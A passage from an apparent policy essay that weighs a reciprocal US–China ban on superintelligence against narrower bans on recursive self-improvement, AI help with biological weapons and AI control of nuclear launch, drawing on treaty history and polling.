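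The most direct answer to the objection is to make the ban reciprocal. Congress could pass a law that takes effect only when China adopts a matching one, much as Greece and Türkiye joined the landmine treaty on the same day. Neither country would give up anything alone, though each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

A reciprocal offer can still fail if it looks like a trick. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and Trump says America leads "by a lot". Officials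 in Beijing could easily see a freeze on those terms as also an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Enforcing a ban could require oppressive measures even if every major power joined it. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, because better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Heninger answered that ordinary institutions have held back some technologies for about 50 years without tyranny, and that algorithms would improve much more slowly once money and talent had left the field. This is reasonable support for a ban lasting decades, but it offers little guidance about a permanent one.

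### Whether narrower bans do better

Campaigners could instead seek bans on particular uses or abilities of AI. The table compares a ban on superintelligence with three narrower ones. The ratings are judgements.

| | Superintelligence | Full recursive self-improvement | Help with biological weapons | AI control of nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that it is harmful | Disputed | Disputed | Nearly universal | Nearly universal |
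| What people would give up | Possibly a great deal | Faster AI research | Little, if ordinary biology stays legal | Little |
| Clarity of the line | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Ease of checking | Fair at best, through chips | Poor | Good for public chatbots, poor for private copies | Poor |
| Main opponents | The White House and most leading companies | Developers who rely on AI to do research | Few | Few |

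A ban on AI control of nuclear launch looks the easiest to win. Few leaders want to hand the launch decision to a machine, and no company makes its money from selling such systems. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree partly because, as with the laser ban, neither side was giving up anything it wanted. A treaty would be worth having because a nervous government might later be tempted to automate launch so it could respond faster, but outsiders could hardly verify compliance.

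Help with biological weapons is also widely condemned, and the 1972 convention already bans the weapons themselves. But a model that can explain how a virus spreads may help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems with the capacity to help design such weapons, which could remove a useful biology assistant altogether. A narrower law could forbid companies to provide this help and require them to block it, much as the EU now does with image generators that can make sexual pictures of real people. Companies would find that easier to accept, but it would not stop someone from getting the help from a downloaded model run at home.

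Limits on recursive self-improvement have support from people who disagree about banning superintelligence. Amodei wants a speed limit on self-improvement, and Casar wants a "skinny bill" against it. It is hard to decide where ordinary automation ends and recursive self-improvement begins. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, since most existing evaluations use tasks whose success is easy to check. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced. Legislators could use tests like these to set a threshold, though they would have to keep up with models that improve every few months.

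### Steps toward a broad ban or substitutes for one

The AI Policy Institute's poll provides some evidence that narrower rules reduce support for bans. When the institute asked voters about a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted to ban it. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. Passing a modest law may therefore reduce public pressure for a stronger one. But the voters were choosing between two policies in a survey, and their views might change again if the safeguards failed.

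Partial bans have only sometimes been followed by full ones. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925 and its possession in 1993, but treaties against nuclear tests never led the nuclear-armed states to give up their weapons. Heninger thinks the test bans probably did some good anyway, by helping to keep the weapons from becoming ever more powerful; the largest bomb ever tested exploded in 1961.

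Advocates can judge a narrow ban partly by whether it would create expertise and methods that a broader ban could use. A ban on AI control of nuclear launch would protect against a terrible accident, but it would create no inspectors at AI companies and no way to measure a model's abilities. A rule against AI help with biological weapons would require people who could test models before release, and governments could later ask those people to test for other dangers.

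A limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would come closest to a ban on superintelligence, because many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will do the research. A regulator would need access to the companies' internal operations to measure how much of the work humans still did. If Congress also let the regulator lower the limit to zero when tests went badly, Congress would have created most of what a ban requires without voting for one.
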